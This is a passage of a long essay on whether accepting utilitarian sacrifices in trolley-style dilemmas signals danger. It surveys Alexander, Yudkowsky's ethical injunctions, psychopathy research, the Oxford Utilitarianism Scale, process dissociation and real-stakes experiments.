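Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, goes further. In *Less Utilitarian Than Thou* he says that he often gets called a utilitarian, and is surprised by how much *less* willing he is than most people to do bad things for the greater good. He gives a list of things that many non-utilitarians approve of and that he opposes or doubts:

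- banning "misinformation" or hateful speech
- compulsory public schooling, which he describes as taking children from their families and confining them
- misleading the public to prevent panic
- protests that block traffic, damage property or harass people
- shaming, insulting or publishing private details about people on the "wrong side" of an issue

He argues that each of these breaks an accepted moral rule for a larger benefit. The views that get him called a utilitarian include letting people sell their organs, encouraging people to earn money legally and give it away, and allowing voluntary genetic engineering to prevent disease. He thinks these views upset people because they mix human lives with arithmetic, and that people then explain their discomfort as an objection to "doing evil for the greater good". Philip Tetlock's participants reacted similarly when they condemned a hospital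 administrator for deliberating about money and a child's life.

Someone who isn't a utilitarian can answer that the items on the list do not violate anybody's rights. Most supporters of compulsory schooling, for example, do not think it wrongs children. Alexander tried to pick cases in which one side of the choice was clearly a sacred rule, but people disagree about what the sacred rules cover. The list is therefore better evidence that people disagree about rights than that they are ready to sacrifice them.

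Econlib published a similar argument with a more serious example. During the Vietnam War, the American government conscripted young men on the principle that the ends justify the means, yet most intellectuals oppose utilitarianism, which rests on the same principle. This example is harder to dismiss because conscription sends some people to their deaths for the benefit of others. If the argument is right, many people are willing to sacrifice others but would never call this a utilitarian calculation, and refusing to push the man on the footbridge does not guarantee that a person is harmless.

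*Mix Math and Morality in Moderation* is a blogger's reply to Alexander. The blogger accepts that Alexander is a reasonable person but says he defeats a strawman. The serious worry, in the blogger's view, is that numbers let people disguise selfishness as virtue. Somebody who calculates has to guess how other people feel and decide which consequences to leave out, and can make those choices in a self-serving way without noticing, yet the result looks like a proof. The blogger's example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency businessman convicted of fraud. A colleague testified that he thought utilitarian defences of rules like "don't steal" did not work.

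Yudkowsky and the blogger both think that people who trust their own moral arithmetic will cheat. They disagree about whether someone can accept utilitarianism and still be properly suspicious of the arithmetic. Alexander's conduct suggests that some people can, but he is only one person, and he chose the examples himself. *The Ethics of Scott Alexander*, a survey of his writings, concludes that he is a utilitarian in theory but not in practice. That would make him a good example of someone who accepts a theory without acting on it, though one example is little evidence of how common such people are.

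### When the stakes are enormous

The worked example came out strongly against killing because the killer hoped to save only five people. The result changes if the number of lives goes up while the chance of being right stays at 1 in 100.

| Lives the killer hopes to save | Average lives saved per killing, if 1 in 100 such killers is right | How often the belief must be right to break even |
|---|---|---|
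| 5 | 0.05 | 1 time in 5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 time in 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 time in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1 time in 1 million |
| 8 billion | 80 million | 1 time in 8 billion |

A person who refrains from killing only because the expected result is bad will kill when the stakes are large enough, even if they admit they are 99 per cent likely to be wrong.

One reply is that beliefs about enormous stakes are less reliable than beliefs about small ones. This seems plausible, since more things have to go right for one killing to save a million people than to save five, and people who think they must kill to save the world are often deluded. If they are right once in ten million times, killing to save a million people saves a tenth of a life on average, and the objection fails. But for the reply to work in general, reliability has to fall at least as fast as the stakes rise, and nothing guarantees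 that it does. A person who thinks all of humanity is in danger would have to put the chance of being right below 1 in 8 billion, and it is hard to see how anyone could be justified in being that sure they were wrong.

Counting more side effects counts against killing only up to a point. If each killing also does as much harm as 100 further deaths, through fear, revenge and lost trust, a killing with a 1 in 100 chance of being right still has the better expected result once it might save more than about 10,000 people.

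Harms that grow with the stakes matter much more. Suppose a killing has a 1 per cent chance of saving a million people and a 3 per cent chance of wrecking a peaceful effort that would have saved the same million. On average, it saves 10,000 lives and loses 30,000. Raising the stakes to a billion people then makes the killing worse instead of better. This may be the best answer a calculating utilitarian can give, but it depends on the factual claim that violence is more likely to prevent the good outcome than to bring it about.

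Yudkowsky relies on a claim like this in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he published in April 2026 after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Yudkowsky believes that an AI much smarter than human beings would kill everyone. He wants an international treaty against building one, which governments would enforce with conventional airstrikes if diplomacy failed. But he rejects unlawful violence, chiefly because he thinks it would not work. If one company or researcher stopped, others would carry on, and violence would turn the public and politicians against the cause. He compares it to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not work however certain the diagnosis was.

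Some of his readers disputed the facts. One pointed out that the American revolutionaries took up arms and won. Another, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 80 per cent confident that violent protests do not work but only 40 per cent confident that they backfire. A third wrote that we should not even hope that clear-thinking people will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone.

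Yudkowsky chose this argument because he expected it to work on people who would not be moved by an appeal to good character, so it does not show that calculation is all that restrains him. But a reader who has no other reason to avoid violence will be restrained only as long as they believe it would fail. The same essay gives a stronger reason for restraint, that people need to be able to predict where force will come from and how to avoid it. Lone attackers make that impossible whether or not their attacks succeed.

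### Rules closed to recalculation

A person who has decided in advance never to kill an innocent human being does not consider how many lives are at stake, so a very large number does not change the decision. Yudkowsky's injunctions are rules of this kind. The LessWrong wiki entry *ethical injunction* gives a further reason not to reconsider them case by case. A man planning a murder will confess to a priest only if he expects the priest not to testify. A priest who judged each confession separately might think that breaking the seal would save a life, but if priests were known to do this, the man would not confess. Similarly, in the transplant case, the healthy visitor comes to the hospital because surgeons do not kill visitors for their organs.

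Closed rules sometimes lead to worse outcomes. In the worked example, one person in a hundred really could have saved the five, and under a closed rule that person lets them die. The rule would require the same if a million lives were at stake. Act utilitarians recommend having the rule, but by their own criterion it is wrong to keep it in that case. J. J. C. Smart, himself a utilitarian, called it rule worship to keep a rule when you know that breaking it would be better. Hooker describes a milder conflict, in which your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. A lie would keep the peace and nobody would find out. The best decision procedure leads you to tell the truth, but by the same criterion that is the wrong act.

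Yudkowsky himself was unwilling to accept the full consequences of the verdict. In *Ethical Injunctions* he discusses the sinking of the *Hydro*, a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear research during the Second World War. When the ferry's watchman caught Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs on board, they told him they were escaping the Gestapo, and he let them stay. Haukelid thought about warning him, decided it might endanger the mission, and shook his hand instead. The sinking killed eighteen people.

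The sinking comes very close to what the rule about innocent people who have helped you is supposed to prevent, yet Yudkowsky wrote that he could not say a word against it. He also thought that Germany very likely would not have built a bomb anyway, so the belief that justified the sinking was probably false, though the saboteurs could not have known that. The case shows both why people want exceptions when the stakes are high and how easily the reason for an exception turns out to be mistaken. Yudkowsky ended by doubting that he could endorse injunctions that hold in every situation.

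Large stakes also cause trouble for a utilitarian who is choosing a rule in advance. Suppose 100 people each believe that one killing would save a million lives, and one of them is right. If they all follow a rule against killing, they spare 100 lives and lose a million. A utilitarian would not choose this rule for its expected results unless such beliefs are right less than one time in a million or the killings would do damage comparable to a million deaths. Allowing no exceptions to the rule protects a person from bad reasoning in the heat of the moment, but a utilitarian still needs a reason to allow none, and that reason faces the same objection.

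Most defenders of rules allow exceptions. Hooker's rules include one about preventing disaster, which overrides the rest. This is sensible, but a person about to kill for the sake of humanity will be certain that the disaster rule applies. Many deontologists make the same exception, holding that it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save five but not to save a million. Anscombe did not, and would have refused to have an innocent man executed even to prevent a hydrogen bomb war. Anyone who would make an exception there has accepted that saving enough lives can justify killing an innocent person, whether or not they would push the man off the footbridge.

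## The case that it depends on why the verdict was accepted

Two people who would both push the man off the footbridge may have different reasons: one cares a great deal about the five workers on the track, while the other doesn't much mind that the man dies. If so, the verdict alone is neither a warning sign nor a reassurance, because its significance depends on how the person arrived at it.

A theory from the psychologist Joshua Greene explains how people could reach the same verdict in such different ways. In 2001, Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they answered sacrificial dilemmas, and argued that two processes compete. The thought of harming somebody sets off a quick emotional reaction against it, while slower reasoning about the outcome favours saving more lives. Patil et al. (2021) point out that, on this theory, the two processes work independently. A person may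 therefore accept the push because their reasoning is unusually strong or because their emotional reaction is unusually weak.

### Callousness in ordinary students

Earlier research had found that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in emotion, accept sacrifices more often than others. In *The mismeasure of morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) looked for a milder version of the same pattern in people without brain damage. They gave 208 undergraduates 14 sacrificial dilemmas, including the switch, footbridge and transplant cases. In another, a submarine captain can shoot an injured crewman so that the oxygen lasts for everyone else. The students answered whether they would make each sacrifice on a four-point scale, from a firm no to a firm yes, and filled in three personality questionnaires.

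| Questionnaire | What it measures | A statement that high scorers agree with | Correlation with utilitarian verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | Low empathy, callousness, thrill-seeking | "I like to see fist-fights" | 0.38 |
| Machiavellianism | Cynicism, detachment, manipulativeness | It is best to tell people what they want to hear | 0.35 |
| No Meaning | Finding life meaningless | Life is hardly worth getting out of bed for | 0.21 |

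Squaring the correlation of 0.38 gives 0.14, which means that differences in psychopathy scores account for about 14 per cent of the variation in how readily the students gave the utilitarian verdict. The other 86 per cent comes from other factors, including chance. A correlation of 0.38 is still fairly large for a study of personality. If half of the students had accepted the sacrifices and half had scored high on psychopathy, a correlation of this size would mean that 69 per cent of the accepters were high scorers, against 31 per cent of the rejecters.

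Men scored higher on psychopathy than women and gave more utilitarian verdicts, but the correlation remained when Bartels and Pizarro controlled for sex. It also remained when they controlled for some students' wish to make a good impression. Psychopathy and Machiavellianism each predicted the verdict separately, but finding life meaningless did not once the other two were controlled for.

Bartels and Pizarro concluded that people can reach the verdict in at least two ways, through a habit of deliberating about moral questions or through a weak aversion to causing someone's death. They thought it unlikely that most people who believe in utilitarianism have psychopathic traits, and their questionnaire could not show that any student was a psychopath in the clinical sense. They also imagined a man who would give the utilitarian verdict but whom nobody would call a utilitarian, because he likes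 the idea of pushing someone off a bridge whether or not it saves any lives.

### Four doubts about the correlation

In *Sometimes Psychopaths get it Right*, the philosopher Tyler Paytas (2014) defended utilitarians against Bartels and Pizarro, who had written of answers that are "endorsed primarily by individuals who are likely perceived as less moral". He objected that a correlation does not show that such people are the main endorsers. Suppose 20 of 200 people are callous, and all 20 accept the sacrifice, as do half of the other 180. The correlation between callousness and the verdict is then 0.30, not far below the real one, but only 20 of the 110 people who accept are callous.

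Paytas also objected that nobody could tell how callous the "high" scorers were. Bartels and Pizarro called the top third of their students high, so "high" meant only high relative to the other students. If the scale ran to 100 and clinical psychopathy began at 80, a group averaging 12 might count as high because the rest averaged 5. Even the top third for psychopathy leaned only slightly towards sacrifice, averaging about 0.3 on a scale from −2 to +2.

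His next objection was about self-interest. In nine of the 14 stories, killing one person also saves the killer's own life. The submarine captain, for example, will suffocate with the crew if he does not shoot. A selfish person could find that appealing without caring about the greater number. The results fit this objection, since the correlation with psychopathy averages 0.27 in those nine stories and 0.15 in the other five. Self-interest probably explains part of the link but not all of it, because the correlation is 0.20 in the footbridge case, where the killer gains nothing.

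Finally, Bartels and Pizarro asked students to predict what they *would* do, not to make a moral judgement. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, later put both questions to 283 Americans. Psychopathy correlated at 0.22 with saying that the sacrifice was right and at 0.37 with saying that one could carry it out. The second figure is almost the same as the one Bartels and Pizarro found. So Paytas was right that the wording matters, but the result is no more comforting, since anyone worried about violence should care more about whether people say they could do it than whether they say it would be right.

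The rest of Paytas's reply concerns whether the utilitarian verdict is correct. He imagines a collapsing building in which you can save either your own life or a stranger's leg. Utilitarians and deontologists agree that you should save your life. A selfish person will see this at once, but an exceptionally selfless one may get it wrong. Callous people can therefore be the most likely to give the right answer, and the fact that they favour an answer is no evidence against it. Bartels and Pizarro had themselves said that the character of a theory's supporters cannot settle whether it is true. But Paytas's argument does not show that the people who give the answer are safe to be around.

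### Whether people who accept sacrifices care more about strangers

If people usually give the verdict out of concern for the many, they should show that concern elsewhere. Paytas thought callous people might push the man but would not give their spare income to famine relief. Kahane and colleagues checked this in four online studies of American participants.

In one study, 194 people answered four dilemmas like the footbridge case, then judged cases of ordinary dishonesty, such as an underpaid executive padding an expense account by about $3,000 a year. Those who accepted the sacrifices were more lenient about the cheating (a correlation of 0.25). Most of this link came from people high in psychopathy. A utilitarian might forgive a lie that does some good, but padding an expense account benefits only the executive.

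The 283 people who answered both questions about sacrifice also read two sorts of dilemma. In some, the killing would save only strangers, while in others it would also save the participant. Participants with low psychopathy scores were about equally willing to say they would kill in either case. Those with high scores were more willing to say so when their own lives were at stake. Someone adding up lives impartially should give their own life the same weight as any other, so comparing answers to the two sorts of dilemma gives a way to distinguish the two routes to the verdict, which a single footbridge question does not.

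In another study, 190 people answered questions about duties that utilitarian philosophers emphasise in real life, such as helping poor people abroad and making sacrifices for future generations. Their answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with whether they thought it wrong to push the man. People who accepted these duties said they would give more of an imaginary $100 bonus to charity, and they judged torture to be more wrong than others did (a correlation of 0.23).

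The same study offers a little evidence on Elizabeth Anscombe and Jamie Mayerfeld's fear that people who accept terrible things in stories will come to accept them in the world. If the footbridge verdict went with a general tolerance of harm, the people who gave it should have been more tolerant of torture, but the correlation was only 0.04. With 190 people, however, a correlation below about 0.14 is hard to distinguish from zero, and the dilemmas involved trolleys and similar cases rather than ticking bombs.

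The last study replaced general questions with seven short stories that set the greater good against a person's own interests or loyalties. In one, a man can save either his mother or a peace negotiator whose work will save many lives. Again, people who accepted the sacrificial killings were no more likely to choose the greater good. The 232 participants could also give away some or all of a real bonus of up to one dollar. Their answers to the sacrificial dilemmas and the stories did not predict how much they gave, and neither did their psychopathy scores. The sum may have been too small to matter, since 41 per cent gave nothing, but the result is a reason for caution about everything else people in these studies said about themselves.

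The link with psychopathy was not completely consistent either. In three of the four studies, people with higher scores thought the sacrifices less wrong, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.32. In the fourth, on real-life duties, the correlation was only 0.05, which could easily be chance. Antisocial traits and utilitarian verdicts seem to go together in ordinary samples, but the connection is modest and varies from one group of 200 people to the next.

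Most people who accept a sacrifice are probably neither callous nor utilitarian. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that ordinary morality already holds that saving more lives is better than saving fewer, and lets people break a rule when following it would cause great harm. Hardly anyone agrees with Kant that it is wrong to lie to prevent a murder. On this account, someone who pulls the lever is weighing one familiar moral reason against another, and breaking a rule in one emergency does not move them towards utilitarianism.

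This third route helps to explain why four in five people accept the utilitarian verdict in the switch case. A trait that only a small minority have to any serious degree cannot be the reason for most of those answers.

### Two ways of being utilitarian

In March 2017, disability activists stopped the philosopher Peter Singer from speaking online to a student club in Canada. They objected to his view that it can be right to end the life of a severely disabled baby. The club was part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to find the best ways of helping others, and had invited Singer because his writing on charity helped inspire the movement.

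Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, use this incident to introduce a model of utilitarian thinking with two dimensions, instrumental harm and impartial beneficence. Everett et al. separated the same two attitudes in their work on trust. The activists were protesting against Singer's acceptance of instrumental harm, while the students admired his impartial beneficence. A consistent utilitarian accepts both, because he will sacrifice himself or other people whenever doing so increases total welfare. Kahane and colleagues thought that everyone else might hold one attitude without the other.

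The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale began as 94 statements. Its developers asked 11 moral philosophers, including Singer and some opponents of utilitarianism, how well each statement separated utilitarians from other people. After revisions, 960 users of an online survey site rated the remaining 77. The developers then looked for groups of statements that people tended to accept or reject together, and kept nine statements for the final scale.

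Four of the nine measure instrumental harm. They say that:

- it is right to harm an innocent person if this is necessary to help several others
- a government should use political oppression for a short time if nothing else will secure the people's well-being
- it is permissible to torture an innocent person if that is needed to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds
- innocent people sometimes have to die as collateral damage if more are saved overall

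The other five measure impartial beneficence. They state that a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save somebody's life, that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it, that we should not favour people who are close to us, that failing to help is as bad as doing harm, and that it is wrong to keep money we don't need when it could do a lot of good elsewhere.

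A new group of 282 people filled in the scale along with other questionnaires. The people who held one attitude were rather different from those who held the other.

| Measure | Correlation with instrumental harm | Correlation with impartial beneficence |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Concern for people in trouble | −0.16 | 0.33 |
| Identifying with all of humanity | −0.19 | 0.33 |
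| Amount of an imaginary $100 bonus given to charity | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Wanting to protect the environment for future people | −0.21 | 0.14 |

The figures of 0.09 and 0.03 could be due to chance. Callousness is therefore associated with accepting harm to others, as it was among Bartels and Pizarro's students, but not clearly with the rest of utilitarianism. People who care most about strangers tend to be slightly less willing to harm anyone for the greater good.

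The two halves of the scale had a correlation of only 0.14 in this group and 0.04 in the larger one. Among 81 people who worked on or studied moral philosophy at an advanced level, it was 0.75. Philosophers who accept instrumental harm usually accept impartial beneficence too, presumably because both follow from one theory. Other people may accept instrumental harm without holding any such theory. The gap is probably exaggerated, however, because Kahane and colleagues deliberately recruited from places with strong and opposite views, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism and the conservative Anscombe Bioethics Centre. A sample drawn from both extremes will show a stronger correlation than one drawn from philosophers in general.

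People high in impartial beneficence were also somewhat readier to accept the sacrifice in footbridge-style dilemmas, with a correlation of 0.21, although Kahane and colleagues had found no connection between sacrifice and concern for strangers in their 2015 studies. They thought the wording might be responsible, because the new dilemmas asked whether "Adam" should push the man and some of the earlier ones had asked about "you". They also sorted the 282 people by whether they scored high or low on each half of the scale. Of the 97 who were high on instrumental harm, 50 were also high on impartial beneficence. So even among people with a general willingness to harm others for the greater good, a much broader attitude than a single trolley verdict, about half held strongly impartial views.

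The scale has no item like the choice between torture and dust specks, because its torture statement is about what a person may do to somebody. People who choose torture over the specks seem more likely to get there through arithmetic, or through the step-by-step argument, than through indifference to the one victim, since someone indifferent to fifty years of torture has no obvious reason to care about dust specks.

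### Separating concern for the five from indifference to the one

People's answers to an ordinary sacrificial dilemma don't show which of the two routes they took, because saving more people always requires harming somebody. Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, addressed this by adapting a method called process dissociation. They gave people two versions of each dilemma, one in which the harm leads to the better outcome and one in which it does not.

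Suppose that pushing the man saves five workers' lives in the worthwhile version, but only saves them from a few bruises in the pointless version. Someone who cares about outcomes will push in the worthwhile version and refuse in the pointless one. Someone who hates causing harm will refuse in both. Someone who cares about neither outcomes nor causing harm may push in both.

The method turns this pattern into two numbers between 0 and 1. Call concern for outcomes *U* and aversion to harm *D*.

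1. The model assumes that outcomes decide a person's answer in a share *U* of the dilemmas. In these, the person refuses pointless harm and accepts worthwhile harm.
2. In the remaining dilemmas, a share 1 − *U*, aversion to harm decides the answer with probability *D*. The person then refuses both kinds of harm.
3. If neither has any effect, the person accepts both kinds.
4. The person should therefore refuse pointless harm with probability *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*, and worthwhile harm with probability (1 − *U*) × *D*.
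5. Subtracting the second from the first leaves *U*. Dividing the second by 1 − *U* gives *D*.

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten dilemmas in both versions. Both refuse the worthwhile harm four times out of ten, so they would get the same score on an ordinary questionnaire. But Anna refuses the pointless harm nine times and Ben only five.

| | Refuses pointless harm | Refuses worthwhile harm | Concern for outcomes (*U*) | Aversion to harm (*D*) |
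|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Ben | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 0.4 ÷ 0.9 = 0.44 |

Anna hates harming people but will do it when enough depends on it. Ben will often harm someone for almost no reason. If either of them is dangerous, it is Ben, but his answers to the usual dilemmas would not show it.

Conway and Gawronski's experiments suggest that the two numbers measure different things. Giving participants a second mental task while they answered reduced their concern for outcomes but left their aversion to harm unchanged. When the experimenters made the harm more vivid to arouse empathy, aversion to harm rose and concern for outcomes stayed the same. Greene's theory predicts both results.

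The method also helps explain the difference between men and women that Bartels and Pizarro had to allow for. In *Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas*, Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski (2015) reanalysed 40 studies and found that women were more averse to harm than men by a little over half a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out scores are). Men were more concerned with outcomes, but by only a tenth of a standard deviation. Men accept more sacrifices mainly because they are less averse to the harm, and only slightly because they care more about outcomes.

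Conway then returned to antisocial traits in a study with Bartels and Pizarro. *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments* reports that people with higher scores for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and meaninglessness again gave more utilitarian verdicts, but because they had a weaker aversion to harm, not a stronger concern for outcomes. In later work, antisocial traits also went with less concern for outcomes, though that drop was smaller than the drop in aversion to harm. This is Ben's pattern. In an online debate with Kahane in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Conway said that these people "leap at the opportunity to cause harm for the flimsiest reason".

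People who care a lot about being moral showed the opposite pattern, scoring high on both concern for outcomes and aversion to harm, as Anna does. They want to save the five but also don't want to harm the one, so their final answers are similar to other people's. Most of these findings disappeared when the researchers looked only at ordinary dilemmas, where high scores on the two measures cancel out.

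Conway et al. (2024) say in *Is it fair to kill one to save five* that the two numbers describe patterns in people's answers, not philosophical commitments or psychological mechanisms. Someone who clicks at random will refuse about half of each kind of harm, which gives a *U* of 0 and a *D* of 0.5, close to Ben's scores, so a bored participant can look much like a callous one. Ten pairs of dilemmas are also far too few to measure one person accurately, so the method is better for describing groups than for identifying individuals.

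### What Conway and Kahane still disagree about

Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018) replied to *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*. They used process dissociation and philosophers' answers to argue that accepting a sacrifice expresses genuine moral concern, in philosophers and in ordinary people. Among 273 people with a postgraduate degree in philosophy, those who called themselves consequentialists accepted sacrifices more often than deontologists and virtue ethicists did. This would be hard to explain if the verdict had nothing to do with the moral theory a person holds.

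The two sides mean different things by concern for the greater good. Conway's *U* measures whether people's answers change when more lives depend on them, while Kahane's real-life questions measure whether people think they owe anything to strangers in distant countries. Someone can easily score high on *U* without thinking they owe those strangers anything. In a footbridge dilemma, all six people are close by and the person who pushes gives up no money, so preferring five lives to one shows no unusual generosity.

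Kahane also doubts that careful reasoning is as admirable as Greene's theory makes it sound. Nobody needs to think hard to know that five is more than one, so the effort may go into overcoming a strong feeling that the push is wrong. People can overcome good feelings too, and someone might need the same sort of effort to suppress an urge to help and walk away from a train wreck.

By the end of their debate, the two agree that ordinary people rarely apply a moral theory to these stories, and that someone's willingness to push a man off a bridge does little or nothing to predict their willingness to give up their own income or life.

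Conway's findings are more useful for predicting violence. To be harmless, a person doesn't have to give money to distant strangers but does have to be reluctant to hurt people without a good reason, and *D* is meant to measure that reluctance. Conway gives the example of a hospital administrator who must decide which patients will go without treatment during a COVID surge. An administrator who struggles with the choice and one who hardly cares might make the same decision. People seem to sense the difference, since participants in the trust experiments thought better of someone who had found the footbridge decision very difficult.

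All of this evidence still consists of answers to questionnaires. They measure callousness, not violence, and people give up nothing by refusing to cause pointless harm in a story. Whether antisocial traits predict what people do when they think the victim is real is a separate question. So is how offenders with diagnosed psychopathy answer the dilemmas, and early studies of them mostly failed to find the link that Bartels and Pizarro found in students.

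### People who act on their concern for strangers

If what a verdict predicts depends on why someone accepted it, people who live by impartial beneficence to an unusual degree should be the reverse of Ben. Many effective altruists, for example, have pledged to give at least a tenth of their income to charities that do a lot of good for the money. Kahane and colleagues calculate that in Britain, where the median salary was about £27,000, a tenth would be £2,700 a year, about 16 times the median donation of £168.

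Giving a kidney to a stranger is rarer and harder to fake. Kahane and colleagues describe several studies comparing such donors with other people. On average, the donors had a larger right amygdala, a part of the brain that responds to signs of fear, and were better at recognising fear in other people's faces. They reported more concern for people in trouble. Their concern also fell less sharply as the other person became more distant, so they cared more about strangers than most people do.

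Psychopathy shows nearly the opposite pattern. Researchers have linked it to a smaller amygdala, weaker responses to frightening things and difficulty recognising frightened faces. The kidney donors and the callous students therefore seem to lie towards opposite ends of a single range of how strongly other people's distress affects them.

These findings bear on the footbridge only indirectly, because they concern the donors' feelings and perceptions, not their verdicts. The two-dimensional model suggests that donors would score high on impartial beneficence, which is measured partly by a statement about giving away a kidney, but no higher than other people on instrumental harm. If their aversion to hurting people is as strong as their concern for strangers, many of them would refuse to push the man. We could then infer as little about generosity from a refusal as we can about violence from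 acceptance.

Another way to look for impartial concern is to ask about self-sacrifice, since callousness can make it easier to accept the death of the man on the bridge but gives nobody a reason to jump in his place. Earlier studies had linked cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a first answer before accepting it, to utilitarian verdicts about sacrificing other people, but the evidence on self-sacrifice was mixed. *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Simpson, 2024) applied process dissociation to both kinds of dilemma and concluded that reflection drives the utilitarian answer in each.

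## Do hypothetical choices predict choices with real victims?

Process dissociation can separate callous answers from concerned ones, but it still relies on what people say about imaginary victims. A few teams of psychologists and economists have set up real-stakes dilemmas, experiments in which participants believe they will really hurt somebody or lose something through their choice. The difference between what people say is right, or say they would do, and what they do is called the judgement–behaviour gap.

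This gap raises the question of whether people on average choose differently when the stakes are real, and the separate question of whether a person's hypothetical answers predict what that person will do.

Suppose 100 people say how often they will go to the gym next month, and each goes half as often as they said. Their predictions are twice as high as their actual attendance, but the people who predicted the most visits still make the most. Now suppose 50 of the 100 say they will go on Saturday and 50 do, but 25 of those who go had said they would stay at home. The answers give the right total but don't help predict which people will go.

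To judge whether someone who says they would push the man off the footbridge is dangerous, we need to know whether a person's hypothetical choices predict their real ones. The average difference between hypothetical and real choices also matters, because if many people who say they would never sacrifice anyone do so when faced with a real choice, a refusal on a questionnaire is not very reassuring.

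### Shocks for money and meals for orphans

In 2012 Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues gave people the chance to make money by letting somebody else receive mild electric shocks. On average, people said they would give up more money to spare the other person than they gave up when the shocks were real. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) wrote that they knew of no other direct comparison of hypothetical moral judgement and real behaviour. But the choice was not a sacrificial dilemma, because harming the other person saved nobody. The experiment therefore shows that people are more selfish than they expect to be, not that they are more utilitarian.

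In 2014, Natalie Gold, Andrew Colman and Briony Pulford ran an experiment closer to the trolley problem. Participants saw photographs and short biographies of children at an orphanage in northern Uganda. In a computer animation, five of the children were about to lose a meal, and the participant could click a switch so that one other child lost a meal instead. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes this set-up and reports that participants knew the donation to the orphanage would depend on their decisions.

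In the real version, 80 per cent of British participants and 49 per cent of Chinese participants clicked the switch. In the hypothetical version, 91 per cent of the British and 73 per cent of the Chinese said they would. People were less willing to sacrifice the one child when the choice was real, and the difference was larger in China.

The same researchers later added a counterpart to the footbridge, in which the participant had to drag a photograph of one child into the path of the threat. As usual, more people judged the sacrifice permissible in the switch version than in the footbridge version, but the researchers found no significant difference in what people did between the two versions. People's judgements of what was right had some relation to their actions. This is a first sign that the answers can tell us something about how individuals will act, even when average judgements and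 average behaviour differ.

Losing a meal is very different from being hit by a trolley. The children would not have had these meals without the experiment, so they were better off whatever the participant chose, and the loss happened weeks later on another continent.

Real stakes can also change people's moral judgements. In Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, participants judged decisions that someone was actually making in the laboratory, with quiz contestants' winnings at stake. Their judgements differed from those of people who only read about the corresponding case.

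### Virtual trolleys

Other researchers kept the deaths in the story but made it more vivid by putting people into virtual-reality versions of the dilemmas. Indrajeet Patil and colleagues did this in 2014, and Kathryn Francis and colleagues in 2016. In both studies, people made the utilitarian choice more often in virtual reality than on paper.

Choices in virtual reality may not fall between questionnaire answers and real choices, so a tendency seen in a headset may not be stronger in real life. Bostyn and colleagues pointed out that nobody had any real behaviour to compare with behaviour in virtual reality. Participants know that nobody will die, and they may be responding to the vividness of the scene or treating it as a game.

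*Trolley dilemma in the sky* describes a similar test in a simulator, in which civilians and military cadets made decisions about remotely piloted aircraft. Both groups tended to sacrifice one person to save five, as people do in written dilemmas, and their willingness changed with the value of the person they would sacrifice. The setting also had a surprisingly strong effect. People with more of a stake in a particular scenario or its hypothetical victims made different choices and gave different reasons for them. This makes it hard to infer a general willingness to harm from a single answer.

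### Five mice and one mouse

Bostyn, a social psychologist at Ghent University in Belgium, wanted a real trolley problem with a victim in the room. Human victims would have had to agree to take part, and the victim in a trolley case has not agreed to anything. So he and his colleagues used mice. The experiment went as follows:

1. A group of 208 students answered ten sacrificial dilemmas online, rating from 1 to 5 how appropriate each sacrifice would be. They also filled in questionnaires on psychopathy, empathy, enjoyment of hard thinking, the importance they gave to being moral, and feelings for animals.
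2. A week or two later they came to the laboratory one at a time. Since they might have heard of Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, the experimenter told them that this was not one, and that they could leave at any point with full course credit.
3. In the room were a shock machine and two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding a single mouse. The experimenter started a 20-second timer. When it ran out, the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse.
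4. The timer ran out and nothing happened. The machine never delivered a shock, and another experimenter immediately explained this to the student.

Of the 208 students, 192 completed the experiment, one left after seeing the cages, and the rest never came to the laboratory. A separate group of 83 students from the same pool read a description of the situation and said whether they would press the button.

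When the choice was imaginary, 34 per cent of people said they would refuse to sacrifice one mouse to spare the other five, compared with 16 per cent who refused when the cages were in front of them.

Afterwards the students rated how sure they had been that no shock would come, from 0 to 100 per cent, and the average was 55. Bostyn and colleagues stress that only 12 were completely sure, that most of those 12 still felt uncomfortable, and that the average discomfort was 5.3 on a seven-point scale. Leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results. Still, a typical participant thought it slightly more likely than not that the mice would be fine, whereas death in a trolley story is certain.

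### Why the average moves

The orphan and mouse experiments gave opposite results, and a third experiment found no difference. In *Ends versus Means*, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024) put human lives at stake by working with a charity that treats tuberculosis in India. There, 380 euros pays for the treatment of five patients, one of whom would otherwise have died. The 593 participants, mostly students, learned that a donation of this size was about to go to one Indian state. They could redirect it to another state, in which case the researchers would triple it, saving three lives on average instead of one. On the screen, a skull moved along a track towards three figures, and pulling a slider sent it towards one figure instead.

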